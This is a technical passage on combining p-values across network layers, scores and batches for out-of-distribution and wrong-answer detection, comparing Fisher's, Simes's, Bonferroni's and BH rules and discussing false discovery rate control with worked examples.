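Across layers, Fisher's rule outperforms Simes's in all four comparisons, by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points. Across channels, Simes's rule does better in all four, by 1.1 to 7.8 points. The choice of score matters more than the choice of rule in the best version, where replacing the maximum with the mean lowers performance by 5.3 points and changing either rule lowers it by only 1.1.

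Haroush and colleagues infer that abnormality tends to spread through the layers, which suits Fisher's rule. For the channels, they suggest that either only a few in a layer respond, or the channels are so strongly correlated that Fisher's sum becomes uninformative.

The first explanation must involve more than one or two channels. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so a channel's smallest possible p-value is about 0.002. In a layer with 512 channels, Simes's rule then gives a value of 0.05 or less only if at least 21 channels are that extreme. Bonferroni's rule would always give 1, since 512 × 0.002 is above 1.

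Another of their experiments supports this reading, since using a random tenth of the channels in each layer lowered the average power only from 96.4% to 95.2%. If one or two channels held all the evidence, a random tenth would usually miss them. But if 21 of 512 respond, a random tenth will contain about two of them, and two extreme p-values among 51 give almost the same Simes value as 21 among 512.

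The 96.4% is probably a little optimistic, because Haroush and colleagues picked the best of eight versions on the same 18 settings they used to compare it with rival detectors. They also calibrated on training images in that comparison. In the valid test, which used held-out images and covered 12 of the settings, MaSF detected 98.1%, the same as its average over those 12 in the main benchmark. Fisher's rule at both levels detected 97.3%, so the small advantage of using Simes's rule across channels remained.

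#### Correlated layers in DenseNet

GRAM came closest to MaSF in performance. It measures how far the products of channel activations fall outside the range seen in training and adds up the deviations over all layers. On ResNet, average power was 97.7% for MaSF and 94.8% for GRAM. On DenseNet, the two were nearly equal, at 95.2% and 95.1%. In the worst case, with CIFAR-100 as normal and house numbers as abnormal, MaSF detected 83.7% and GRAM 89.3%.

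Haroush and colleagues suspect that correlation is the cause. In ResNet, the correlation between layers' statistics falls quickly with distance, but in DenseNet even distant layers are correlated. This makes Fisher's statistic vary more on normal images, which raises the threshold and lowers power. They tried grouping weakly correlated layers, applying Fisher's rule within each group and combining the groups with Simes's rule, but this improved results only marginally. Correlation may therefore be only part of the explanation, and GRAM also starts from different scores.

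#### Cropped photographs and similar classes

The benchmark's abnormal images may be easier to detect than most. The main results used LSUN photographs that had been shrunk to fit the network, while an additional experiment used cropped ones. With DenseNet as the network and CIFAR-100 as the normal collection, MaSF detected 97.2% of the shrunken photographs but only 47.8% of the cropped ones. Both sets show the same kind of scenes, so much of what MaSF detected was probably a trace of the shrinking. Such a trace could easily show up at every layer, which would favour Fisher's rule.

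Abnormal images that resemble the normal ones are even harder to detect. With CIFAR-100 as normal and CIFAR-10 as abnormal, MaSF on ResNet detected 5.7% of the abnormal images, barely more than the 5% that random flagging would catch. A much simpler detector, which flags an image when the classifier's highest class probability is low, caught 17.6%. Early layers respond to edges and textures, which are similar in both datasets, so including those layers mostly adds noise.

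The simple detector has the opposite weakness. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, it caught none of the random-noise images, while MaSF caught them all.

Giving the final layer more weight in Fisher's sum helped with similar classes, up to a point. The table averages over four pairings of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

| Final layer's share of the weight | Power on similar classes | Power on the main benchmark |
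|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17.3% | 96.7% |
| 10% | 20.2% | 96.8% |
| 25% | 23.2% | 94.2% |
| 50% | 23.1% | 72.2% |

The collapse at 50% happens because p-values cannot go below a minimum. On ResNet with CIFAR-100, the final layer has 100 channels, but there are only 500 calibration images per class. Both normal and abnormal images received the lowest possible p-value, so the power at a 5% false alarm rate fell to zero.

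### Five named rules, three different detectors

Li and colleagues compared more rules on the same scores. Their framework, MLOD, computes a p-value at each of several layers and combines the p-values with BH, adaptive BH, the Benjamini-Yekutieli version of BH, Fisher's rule or the Cauchy test. In the main experiment, the score was an image's distance to its 50th nearest normal image, measured at different layers of an 18-layer ResNet. The table gives averages over five collections of abnormal images.

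| Rule | CIFAR-10: FPR95 | CIFAR-10: AUROC | CIFAR-100: FPR95 | CIFAR-100: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 24.1% | 0.958 | 67.8% | 0.834 |
| BH | 10.7% | 0.845 | 45.6% | 0.888 |
| Adaptive BH | 10.3% | 0.845 | 42.8% | 0.890 |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli | 10.6% | 0.843 | 45.5% | 0.879 |
| Cauchy | 9.5% | 0.978 | 41.6% | 0.928 |
| Fisher | 7.5% | 0.969 | 34.8% | 0.933 |

Every rule detects many more abnormal images than the last layer alone. With CIFAR-10, Fisher's rule reduces the share of missed images from 24.1% to 7.5%.

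The three rows with BH-type rules should be identical. MLOD flags an image if BH rejects at least one layer, which is the Simes test. Adaptive BH estimates how many null hypotheses are true and loosens the cutoffs to match. In the version that Li and colleagues describe, it does this only after ordinary BH has rejected at least one layer, so it can reject additional layers without flagging any more images. Benjamini-Yekutieli only divides BH's cutoffs by the harmonic number, so it flags the same images as BH when both are set to the same false alarm rate.

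The differences between these rows show roughly how much the reported numbers can vary for reasons unrelated to the rule. For CIFAR-100, this variation is 2.8 points, clearly less than Fisher's 8-point lead over the best BH row. For CIFAR-10, Fisher's lead is also 2.8 points, which is less convincing.

#### The low AUROC of the BH rules

On CIFAR-10, the BH rules appear to have a much lower AUROC than the last layer alone, even though they miss fewer than half as many images. Li and colleagues report the lower AUROC without explaining it, but it probably comes from how they calculated the area under the curve.

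The FPR95 and AUROC reported for BH on one abnormal collection, photographs of textures, can't both describe the same ranking of the same images. The FPR95 is 20.7%, so the power is 79.3% at a 5% false alarm rate. AUROC is the average power over all false alarm rates from 0 to 100%, and power can't fall as the false alarm rate rises. The AUROC must therefore be at least 0.95 × 0.793 = 0.753, but the reported value is 0.653.

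A second experiment has the same problem. It used energy scores, which are computed from a classifier's raw outputs, on MSDNet, a network with five exits that each produce a classification. The reported AUROC is 0.940 for BH and 0.672 for Benjamini-Yekutieli, although both rules rank images in the same order. The Benjamini-Yekutieli results for energy scores are also identical to those for another score, ODIN, in every column, which suggests a copying error. These AUROC values are therefore no reason to avoid Simes's rule.

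Li and colleagues define Fisher's rule with its textbook chi-squared threshold and say that they measured FPR95 when the detector accepted approximately 95% of normal images. The textbook threshold causes too many false alarms when layers are positively correlated. If they left it uncorrected, some of Fisher's extra detections came with extra false alarms. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, and by that measure Fisher's rule and the Cauchy test are about equal, each slightly ahead on one collection.

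#### When combining makes detection worse

With energy scores on MSDNet and CIFAR-10 as normal, combining the five exits helped on three abnormal collections and hurt on two:

| Abnormal images | FPR95, last exit | FPR95, BH | FPR95, Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 34.1% | 45.6% | 40.0% |
| Textures | 55.1% | 58.9% | 57.9% |
| iSUN scenes | 33.3% | 25.9% | 22.7% |
| LSUN, resized | 31.6% | 23.6% | 21.0% |
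| LSUN, cropped | 5.9% | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| Average | 32.0% | 31.6% | 29.1% |

For house numbers, the earlier exits were apparently less informative than the last one, but they must have held some evidence. If the last exit had held all of it, Simes's rule should have lost less than Fisher's, but it lost more.

The average gain here is 2.9 points, compared with 16.6 points for nearest-neighbour distances. The two experiments used different networks, so the choice of score may not explain all of the difference. The gain may be smaller here partly because every exit of MSDNet learns the same classification task, so its five energy scores measure much the same thing. Distances at different layers depend on different features.

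Li and colleagues also reported the FPR95 of each exit separately, with CIFAR-100 as the normal data and results averaged over eight abnormal collections. It was 70.8% at the first exit, between 57.1% and 57.8% at the next three, and 59.2% at the last. Fisher's rule over all five, including the poor first exit, reached 50.8%, better than any single exit.

### Combining different kinds of score

Scores from different layers often come from one formula, but Magesh and colleagues combined eleven scores from three formulas on a 34-layer ResNet. Five were Mahalanobis distances, which measure how far an image's features lie from the nearest class average, accounting for how the features normally vary together. Another five were deviations of the kind GRAM uses, and one was an energy score. Their rule raises an alarm in the same way as Simes's, but with stricter cutoffs to allow for dependence between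 the scores and a limited calibration set.

The table gives the power at a 10% false alarm rate with CIFAR-10 as the normal collection. "Combined" refers to their rule.

| Scores | House numbers | ImageNet | LSUN | iSUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 73.2% | 76.8% | 81.2% | 80.1% |
| Mahalanobis, one late layer | 82.8% | 85.5% | 91.0% | 90.0% |
| Mahalanobis, five layers combined | 87.9% | 96.9% | 98.1% | 97.2% |
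| Gram, five layers added up | 96.0% | 92.3% | 95.9% | 95.1% |
| Gram, five layers combined | 95.6% | 92.6% | 96.2% | 95.1% |
| All 11 combined | 97.1% | 97.0% | 98.0% | 97.7% |

The full set of scores detects between 97.0% and 98.0% on every collection. The gain comes mainly from using both kinds of layer score, because Mahalanobis distances are weaker on house numbers, where the Gram scores are strong, and the Gram scores are weaker on ImageNet. The combining rule itself contributes little. For the five Gram scores, it does about as well as adding them.

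Extra scores reduced detection power very little here. On DenseNet, the Gram scores detected only about 80% to 82% of the images from ImageNet, LSUN and iSUN. Adding four of these weak scores to the Mahalanobis and energy scores lowered the power on those collections by less than one percentage point and raised it on house numbers from 94.0% to 94.6%.

CIFAR-100 was harder, and the choice of rule mattered on ResNet. Adding up the five Gram scores detected 71.6% of house numbers, while the BH-based rule detected 58.5%. On LSUN, the figures were 78.4% and 66.6%. The sum may have done better because the evidence is spread over several layers. Another possible reason is that a raw sum keeps the size of an extreme score, while a conformal p-value keeps only its rank. On DenseNet, the two methods were within two percentage points of each other on all four collections.

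#### Simes against Bonferroni and majority voting

Magesh and colleagues also ran a Bonferroni version on the same scores. With CIFAR-10 as normal, the BH-based rule had more power in all eight settings. On average, it missed 3.0% of abnormal images, while the Bonferroni version missed 4.4%. The largest gap was for house numbers on DenseNet, where the BH-based rule detected 94.6% and the Bonferroni version detected 91.1%. With house numbers as normal, both rules detected more than 99% of abnormal images in most settings, so there was little room for a difference.

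This comparison is cleaner than the others because both rules use the same p-values and the same false alarm rate. Its result means that some abnormal images gave several moderately small p-values but no very small one.

Majority voting did much worse. Magesh and colleagues gave each score its own threshold and flagged an image when at least half of the scores exceeded theirs. They set the thresholds to give 10% false alarms overall. On ResNet, the vote detected 81.1% of house-number images, compared with 97.1% for the BH-based rule. On CIFAR-10 as a whole, the vote's power ranged from 81% to 91%. Voting misses abnormal images that affect fewer than half of the scores, and there were evidently many of these.

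### Two tests on a generative model

The scores can also come from a generative model, which learns to assign a likelihood to each image. Such models sometimes assign higher likelihoods to abnormal images than to normal ones, so a low likelihood is not a reliable sign of an abnormal image. Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022) therefore use two other statistics in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*. The *typicality* statistic measures how far an image's log-likelihood lies from the training average, in either direction. Rao's *score* statistic, which is unrelated to a detector's score, measures how strongly training on the image would change the model's parameters. They combine the two p-values with Fisher's rule and find that the combination is more accurate overall.

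A simple case shows why the two statistics complement each other. Normal inputs here are lists of D independent standard normal numbers. For a single input, the score statistic is the squared length of the list, which averages D. The typicality statistic is half the distance between that squared length and D.

Suppose D is 100 and an input has a squared length of 62. Only about 0.1% of normal inputs are shorter. The typicality p-value is 0.008, but the score statistic treats only large values as extreme, so its p-value is 0.999. Fisher's textbook rule gives a combined p-value of 0.047 and flags the input at the 5% level. Stouffer's gives 0.69, because the large p-value outweighs the small one.

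When two inputs are tested together, the score statistic can detect an anomaly that the typicality statistic misses. If both inputs are the same list of numbers, with a squared length of 100, their lengths are typical and the typicality statistic is zero. The score statistic is the squared length of their sum, which is 400. Normal pairs average 200 with a standard deviation of 28, so this pair is about 7 standard deviations above the average.

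### Detecting wrong answers from language models

Language models offer a different kind of score, because a detector can ask the same question many times and compare the answers. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli took 20 answers to each question and computed four scores from earlier work:

- *Semantic entropy* groups answers with the same meaning and is high when the answers are spread over many groups.
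- *Alpha semantic entropy* does the same with a different grouping method.
- The *spectral eigenvalue* score treats the answers as points in a network linked by similarity. It roughly counts the separate clusters.
- *Lexical similarity* adds up the word overlap between pairs of answers. Low overlap suggests a wrong answer.

None of these scores needs access to the model's layers, so they can also work with closed models. The null hypothesis is that the model tends to answer the question correctly. The combination rule is the Benjamini-Hochberg-based one that Magesh and colleagues used on images, with a threshold set by experiment.

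The experiments used four open models, Llama-2-13B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-v2-Lite, and two sets of questions. CoQA has 7,983 questions about given passages, asked as a conversation, and TriviaQA has 9,960 trivia questions. The table gives the range of power over the four models at a 10% false alarm rate, and the average over all eight combinations of model and question set.

| Score | CoQA | TriviaQA | Average of eight |
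|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 50.5–56.7% | 75.9–86.6% | 67.2% |
| Alpha semantic entropy | 56.3–71.3% | 77.8–90.4% | 75.4% |
| Spectral eigenvalue | 61.1–68.1% | 84.8–89.5% | 75.4% |
| Lexical similarity | 40.0–72.8% | 29.6–57.3% | 53.0% |
| All four combined | 57.2–71.0% | 81.7–90.9% | 76.1% |

The combination has the highest average, but by only 0.7 points. On CoQA, the best single score beats it for every model, by 0.4 to 4.4 points. On TriviaQA, the combination is best for three of the four models.

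The main benefit of the combination is that it protects against choosing a bad score. Lexical similarity is the best single score for two models on CoQA and the worst for all four on TriviaQA. A designer who chose it because it detected 68.3% for Llama-3.1 on CoQA would have detected 57.3% on TriviaQA. The combination detected 65.1% on CoQA and 88.0% on TriviaQA.

A larger gain was unlikely because all four scores measure disagreement among the same 20 answers. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, all four scores look normal, so no combination rule can detect the error.

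#### Labels based on word overlap

To determine which answers were wrong, Li, Magesh and Veeravalli compared each answer with a reference answer using ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. They counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.3, and a question as normal if at least 18 of its 20 answers were correct.

This rule makes mistakes. For example, it counts "the French capital" as wrong when the reference answer is "Paris", because the two share no words. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli acknowledge the problem and suggest using a language model to judge the answers instead. They could not collect enough normal questions from another dataset, FactCHD, because the ROUGE-L scores were too low.

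The labels may also favour the lexical similarity score, because both use ROUGE-L. A question whose correct answers vary in wording can get both a high abnormality score and a false label of "wrong". The false alarm then counts as a correct detection.

The cutoff of 18 correct answers out of 20 is also strict. A question with 17 counts as abnormal, and only 2,500 to 3,700 questions in each experiment counted as normal. The reported power therefore measures how well the scores find questions the model answers unreliably, a broader group than those it usually gets wrong.

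The study used only one combination rule, so it gives no evidence on whether Fisher's or Stouffer's rule would work better on scores like these.

### Agreement between studies, and the missing test of Stouffer's rule

Two research groups found that Fisher's rule detects more than Simes's when the p-values come from different layers, and a third found that Simes's rule detects more than Bonferroni's. These results are consistent with an abnormal image shifting several scores but not most of them. Majority voting failed because too few scores shifted. Bonferroni's rule lost power because the shift was spread over more than one score. In the earlier calculation, where three of ten scores shifted, Fisher's rule also detected the most, followed by Simes's and then Bonferroni's.

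These studies use the same few collections of small images and similar networks, so they don't confirm each other independently. If shrinking a photograph leaves a trace at every layer, all of them will overstate the value of adding up evidence across layers. None compared the rules separately on images from similar classes, where the final layer is the most informative and a sparse-signal rule might do better. Bhuyan's 2026 work on pretrained encoders covers larger models, but it combines the p-values by taking their minimum and doesn't show how Fisher's rule would compare.

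The three image-classifier studies and the language-model study don't include Stouffer's rule. It came last of the four rules in the calculation with three shifted scores, and large p-values would reduce its power further, as in the generative-model example. However, adding up Gram scores gave good results, which shows that a plain sum can work well on real networks.

Haroush and colleagues came closest to testing weighted Stouffer. They took an existing detector that used a weighted average of Mahalanobis distances over the layers, with weights learned from examples, and replaced the average with Fisher's rule, which needs no such examples. Average power rose from 83.9% to 86.7%, but the results varied widely. On ResNet with CIFAR-100 as the normal data, power rose from 38% to 90% on LSUN but fell from 67% to 23% on house numbers. The new version also left out a step in which the original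 detector altered each image before scoring it, so the combination rule may not be responsible for all of the change.

Any of these groups could test Stouffer's rule against Fisher's directly, without new networks. They could apply Stouffer's rule to the p-values they already compute, set its threshold from the same held-out images, and compare the two rules at an equal false alarm rate. The comparison should include cropped photographs and similar classes, where the rules could differ most on the current benchmarks.

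## Decide over many inputs: family-wise error or false discovery rate

Each photograph now has one combined p-value, and the operator of the production line must decide about a whole day's photographs. Suppose 100 of the day's 10,000 photographs show defective parts, and the detector flags photographs at the 5% level with 90% power. It flags 495 of the 9,900 normal photographs and 90 of the 100 that show defective parts, so about 85% of its 585 alarms are false.

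As in the earlier example with 1,000 images, most alarms are false because normal photographs far outnumber defective ones. For only 10% of alarms to be false, the detector could flag just one normal photograph for every nine defective ones. Even if it found all 100 defects, it could raise only 11 false alarms, a false alarm rate of about 0.11%.

Bonferroni's rule over the 10,000 photographs keeps the FWER at 5% by flagging only p-values of 0.000005 or less. A conformal p-value can't be that small with fewer than 199,999 calibration photographs. The BH procedure's cutoff at a 10% FDR depends on how many photographs it flags. If it flags 90, the cutoff is 90 × 0.10/10,000 = 0.0009, which a conformal p-value can reach with 1,111 calibration photographs.

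*Semi-supervised multiple testing* (Mary and Roquain, 2021) gives the same number as a rule of thumb. For m inputs and an FDR target of α, if BH could detect k abnormal inputs with exact p-values, it needs about m/(αk) calibration inputs to come close to that power. When half the batch is detectable, five or ten calibration inputs can be enough, however large the batch. When only a few inputs are detectable, the calibration set must be at least about as large as the batch, and Mary and Roquain prove that no other procedure can avoid this in general.

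A detector with 90% power at the 5% level will usually find far fewer than 90 defects at such strict cutoffs. The table assumes that scores for defect-free photographs follow a standard normal distribution and that defects raise the score by 2.93 units, which gives 90% power at the 5% level. It uses exact p-values, and the last column gives the minimum number of calibration photographs needed for a p-value as low as the cutoff.

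| Rule | Cutoff | Normal photographs flagged | Defects flagged | False share of alarms | Calibration photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 5% level | 0.05 | 495 | 90 | 85% | 19 |
| Fixed 0.5% level | 0.005 | 50 | 64 | 44% | 199 |
| BH at 10% FDR | about 0.00036 | 4 | 32 | 10% | about 2,800 |
| Bonferroni at 5% FWER | 0.000005 | 0.05 | 7 | under 1% | 199,999 |

### Choose the error by what follows an alarm

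FWER control suits decisions where a single false alarm would do serious harm, such as stopping the factory or publicly accusing a customer of fraud. The designer has to choose which inputs form the family. With a 5% FWER per day, the operator should expect false alarms on up to 18 days a year.

FDR control suits alarms that go into a review queue. Bates and colleagues give the example of an automated system that flags financial transactions as likely fraud. Someone has to review each flagged transaction and perhaps contact the customer, and limiting the FDR keeps most of that work from being wasted.

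Some projects need to control both the family-wise error rate and the FDR. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) simulates a search of 200 regions of particle-physics data, ten of which contain a signal. It uses BH at a 10% FDR to make a shortlist of regions, but doesn't use that list as its main evidence for a discovery. A shortlist with one false region in ten is useful for choosing where to look next, but would be a poor basis for announcing a new particle.

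A fixed false alarm rate suits decisions that can't wait. A machine that pushes defective parts off a conveyor belt has to act before the next part arrives, but BH can't decide until it has all the day's p-values. BH also makes the decision about one photograph depend on the others. With 10,000 photographs and a 10% target, BH flags a photograph with a p-value of 0.0005 only on days when it flags at least 50 in total. Hennhöfer and Preisach demonstrate this by changing the rest of a batch while keeping one input's score and p-value the same. This dependence is acceptable in a review queue, but hard to justify if each decision affects a different person.

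The fixed level can be chosen to match the reviewers' capacity. If they have time for 50 false alarms a day, the table's 0.5% level is about right. They would find 64 of the 100 defects, twice as many as with BH, but nearly half their alarms would be false. I expect many operators would prefer this to BH when a missed defect costs much more than an inspection.

### What the false discovery rate does not promise

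The FDR is an average over many batches, so the share of false alarms in one batch can be much higher. If 90 of the defects outscore all 1,111 calibration photographs, and we ignore the other ten, BH flags every photograph that outscores the whole calibration set. On average, 8.9 normal photographs do so, but the number depends heavily on one score, the highest in the calibration set.

To find the spread, we can sort all the normal photographs in the calibration set and the day's batch from the highest score down. BH flags the normal photographs that come before the first calibration photograph. Each time, the next photograph belongs to the batch with probability 9,900/11,011, or about 90%. BH therefore flags no normal photographs in 10% of cases, but in 9% of cases it flags at least 23, which makes more than a fifth of its alarms false. A calibration set ten times as large reduces that 9%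 to under 2%.

An operator may want a guarantee about today's list. Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, provide one that holds with a chosen confidence, such as 90%, for every cutoff at once. It works as follows:

1. If scores have no ties, the joint distribution of the normal inputs' p-values depends only on the number of calibration inputs and the number of tests. A computer can therefore simulate it with random numbers, without any real data.
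2. From the simulations, the method finds a curve G(t) such that, with 90% probability, the share of normal p-values at or below t is at most G(t) for every t.
3. A batch of m inputs then contains at most m × G(t) false alarms at cutoff t. Dividing this by the number of flagged inputs gives an upper bound on the false share.

An earlier method used a curve that adds the same constant to every value of t. For a batch of 10,000, a constant of 0.01 would allow 100 extra false alarms at every cutoff, so the bound is useless for short lists. On real data about how strongly drugs bind to their targets, Song and colleagues obtained much tighter bounds.

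Their bounds also let the operator choose the cutoff after looking at the results, whereas BH requires the operator to fix the target in advance. An operator who tries 5%, finds too few alarms and switches to 10% loses the guarantee at both levels.

As with the list of layers, controlling the FDR over a whole batch doesn't control it within each part. Suppose two production lines contribute 5,000 photographs each, and the first has 1,000 obvious defects while the second has none. BH at 10% on the pooled batch gives a cutoff of about 0.011 and flags about 99 normal photographs, so 9% of its alarms are false. About 55 of these come from the second line, where every alarm is false. An operator who manages the lines separately should run BH on each one.

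The FDR places no limit on misses. Hennhöfer and Preisach point out that a rule that never flags anything has an FDR of zero. In Bates and colleagues' experiments on Cover, a dataset of forest types, their detector had an average FDR of 9.9% against a target of 20%, but it found only 1.2% of the abnormal inputs.

The floor on conformal p-values can make BH miss even obvious anomalies when a batch contains only a few. If BH flags anything, it flags at least m/(α(n + 1)) inputs, rounded up. With 10,000 photographs, 1,111 calibration photographs and a 10% target, this minimum is 90, so BH will almost always flag nothing on a day with only 30 defects.

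### Why BH tolerates a shared calibration set

All 10,000 photographs get their p-values from the same calibration set. If that set happens to contain unusually low scores, every new photograph ranks higher and gets a smaller p-value. The p-values are therefore dependent even if the photographs are independent.

The correlation follows from the Beta distribution of the false alarm rate. For a fixed calibration set, the events that two normal photographs each have a p-value of at most t are independent, and each has a probability equal to that set's true false alarm rate. Their covariance over all possible calibration sets is therefore the variance of that rate, which is a(1 − a)/(n + 2), where a is its average. Each event has a variance of a(1 − a), so their correlation is 1/(n + 2). Bates and colleagues show that the correlation is the same for any function of the p-values, including the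 logarithms in Fisher's rule.

They also prove that these p-values satisfy PRDS, the form of positive dependence under which BH keeps its guarantee. The proof requires the normal inputs to be independent of one another and of the calibration set. BH at level α then has an FDR of at most α times the share of normal inputs, which is 9.9% in the example. PRDS was only plausible across layers, but here the designer knows the form of the dependence because it comes from the ranking itself.

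The guarantee still holds only on average over calibration sets. The calibration-conditional p-values described earlier limit the risk of an unlucky set but reduce power somewhat.

### Why Fisher's test fails over a batch

An operator may also want to know whether a batch, such as a delivery of parts, contains any abnormal inputs. This means testing a global null over inputs. Fisher's textbook rule gives too many false alarms here, and Bates and colleagues derive how many.

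A correlation of 1/(n + 2) is tiny, but a batch of m inputs has m(m − 1) ordered pairs. The variance of Fisher's statistic is therefore about 1 + γ times what the textbook assumes, where γ = m/n is the size of the batch relative to the calibration set. As both grow, the false alarm rate of a test at level α approaches

1 − Φ(z / √(1 + γ)),

where z is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. For a 5% level, z is 1.645. With three times as many test inputs as calibration inputs, √(1 + γ) is 2, and the false alarm rate is the probability of exceeding 0.82, which is the 20.5% given earlier.

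| Batch size relative to the calibration set | False alarm rate of Fisher's test at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.8% |
| 1 | 12.2% |
| 3 | 20.5% |
| 10 | 31.0% |

The rate approaches 50% as the ratio grows. These rates are again averages over calibration sets, and the rates for individual sets vary widely. At a ratio of 3, one operator in ten would have a false alarm rate of 71.7% or more.

An obvious correction is to divide Fisher's statistic F by √(1 + γ), but this makes the test far too cautious because it also shrinks the statistic's average. The correction that Bates and colleagues prove valid for large samples leaves the average of 2m in place and stretches only the distance from it. If c is the textbook threshold, the test should reject when

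F ≥ 2m + √(1 + γ) × (c − 2m).

For 3,000 test inputs and 1,000 calibration inputs, the average of F is 6,000, the textbook threshold is about 6,181, and the corrected threshold is about 6,363. Only dividing F by 2 would be equivalent to raising the textbook threshold to about 12,363. A normal batch would almost never reach that threshold, and few abnormal batches would.

Simes's test is valid under PRDS, so it needs no correction here. It is a poor choice if the evidence is spread over many inputs, for the same reasons as with layers.

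### Combine first, then apply BH

With ten layers and 10,000 photographs, the designer has 100,000 p-values. Running BH on all of them and flagging every photograph with at least one rejected p-value controls the FDR over pairs of a photograph and a layer, but not necessarily over the photographs the operator inspects.

Suppose each of the 100 defective photographs has extreme p-values at all ten layers, so there are 1,000 pairs to find. BH at 10% then uses a cutoff of about 0.0011, which rejects all 1,000 of them and about 110 of the 99,000 normal pairs. About 9.9% of the rejected pairs are false, as intended. But the 1,000 true rejections belong to only 100 photographs, while the 110 false ones fall on about 109 different normal photographs if the layers are independent, so more than half of the about 209 flagged photographs are normal.

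The size of the error depends on the pattern of evidence. If each defect shows up at only one layer, BH rejects about 100 true pairs and 11 false ones, and about 10% of the flagged photographs are normal. If the layers' false alarms always fall on the same photographs, that share is also close to 10%, even when defects show up at every layer. The designer usually can't know where a new kind of defect will fall in this range.

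Running BH separately on each layer and merging the ten lists has the same problem. Each list might contain the same 100 defects, plus 11 normal photographs that could differ from list to list. The merged list would then contain 100 defects and up to 110 normal photographs.

The designer can avoid the error by first combining the ten p-values of each photograph into one valid p-value, using any of the rules, and then applying BH to the resulting 10,000 p-values. Each hypothesis is then about one photograph, so the FDR is the expected proportion of false alarms among the flagged photographs.

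Bergamin and colleagues follow this order with their two statistics from generative models, using Fisher's rule for each image and then BH over the images. They describe the guarantee as a limit on the false alarm rate, the rate at which normal images are classified as abnormal. BH does limit that rate, since its cutoff never exceeds the target level, but this is a much weaker guarantee than control of the false discovery rate. In the example with 10,000 photographs, a 10% false alarm rate would allow 990 false alarms.

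With models trained on CIFAR-10, they could control the error only above a certain level, which they attribute to the detector's lower accuracy. But the BH guarantee doesn't depend on accuracy, so invalid p-values are a more likely cause. The p-values could be invalid if, for instance, the two statistics depend on each other when the images are normal.

The same order works for groups of inputs. Bates and colleagues divided 1,000 simulated inputs into 100 groups of ten, combined the p-values in each group with Fisher's rule, and applied BH over the groups. Half the inputs in each bad group were abnormal. Fisher's rule found nearly all the bad groups. Simes's rule, used instead, found none, because the evidence was spread over several inputs and conformal p-values can't be very small.

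They repeated this on real data, following the same design as closely as possible. The table compares power for whole groups with power for individual inputs.

| Dataset | Individual inputs, 20% FDR target | Groups of ten, 10% FDR target |
|---|---|---|
| Mammography | 17.6% | 59.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 41.7% | 96.8% |
| Credit card fraud | 67.9% | 98.1% |

Testing groups gives much higher power despite the stricter target. The operator learns less, however, because a flagged group still contains normal inputs. Group testing suits a factory that rejects whole crates of parts, but not a bank that has to identify a particular transaction.

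### Storey's correction, known anomalies and shifted data

BH is cautious when many inputs are abnormal. If 30% are, BH at 10% has an FDR of at most 7%. Storey's correction estimates the share of normal inputs and relaxes the target accordingly. Abnormal inputs rarely have large p-values, so nearly all the p-values above some value λ, such as 0.5, come from normal inputs. The estimate is

(1 + number of p-values above λ) / (m × (1 − λ)),

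and BH then runs at the target level divided by this estimate. With 3,000 abnormal photographs among 10,000, about 3,500 p-values lie above 0.5. The estimate is 3,501/5,000 = 0.70, and BH runs at 14.3% instead of 10%. With only 100 abnormal photographs, the estimate is 0.99 and the correction changes almost nothing.

Storey's correction can break FDR control for p-values that are merely PRDS. Bates and colleagues prove that it preserves FDR control for conformal p-values if λ is a multiple of 1/(n + 1).

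A designer with examples of known anomalies can also try to make better p-values by training a classifier to separate normal inputs from those anomalies and using its output as the score. Liang, Sesia and Sun (2022), in *Integrative conformal p-values for powerful out-of-distribution testing with labeled outliers*, found that this can do worse than ignoring the known anomalies, especially when there are few of them and the data have many dimensions.

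Liang and colleagues rank each new input twice, once among held-out normal inputs and once among held-out anomalies. The evidence for an anomaly is strongest when the input looks unusual among the normal inputs and typical among the anomalies. The method combines the two ranks and calibrates the result, so the p-value remains valid even if future anomalies look nothing like the known ones. It can also choose automatically among several models. But the p-values of different inputs depend on each other in a more complicated way, and the proof for ordinary conformal p-values doesn't cover them. Liang and colleagues therefore replace plain BH with a procedure that adjusts for this dependence.

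A similar complication arises when the normal inputs have shifted since calibration. If the designer knows how the mix has changed, giving more weight to calibration inputs that resemble current ones can restore valid p-values. Hennhöfer and Preisach note that these weighted p-values need not satisfy PRDS, though a specialised selection procedure controls the FDR for them. The harm from using plain BH may be small. *Almost Controlled* (2026) constructs an example with eight tests where BH's FDR at a 10% target is about 0.1 + 0.188/√n, where n is the number of calibration inputs. This gives 11.9% with 100 calibration inputs and 10.6% with 1,000.

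### Counting abnormal inputs without naming them

Sometimes the evidence shows that many inputs are abnormal but is too weak to identify which ones. Closed testing, which gave lists of layers with FWER control, can also give a lower bound on the number of abnormal inputs. It applies a global test to every subset of the batch and finds the largest subset that the test doesn't reject. If that subset has s of the m inputs, the lower bound is m − s. This bound holds with probability at least 1 − α, because the test wrongly rejects the set of all truly normal inputs with probability at most α, and if it doesn't reject that set, the set has at most s members.

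As a small example, suppose five photographs have combined p-values of 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, and the calibration set is large enough for us to treat them as independent. BH at 5% flags none of them. Fisher's rule gives the following results for the subsets that are hardest to reject at each size:

| Subset | Fisher's p-value |
|---|---|
| All five | 0.0016 |
| 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10 | 0.006 |
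| 0.06, 0.08, 0.10 | 0.018 |
| 0.08, 0.10 | 0.047 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 |

The largest subset that Fisher's rule doesn't reject has one member, so the operator can conclude with 95% confidence that at least four of the five photographs are abnormal. With closed testing, the operator can identify only two of them individually, those with p-values of 0.03 and 0.05.

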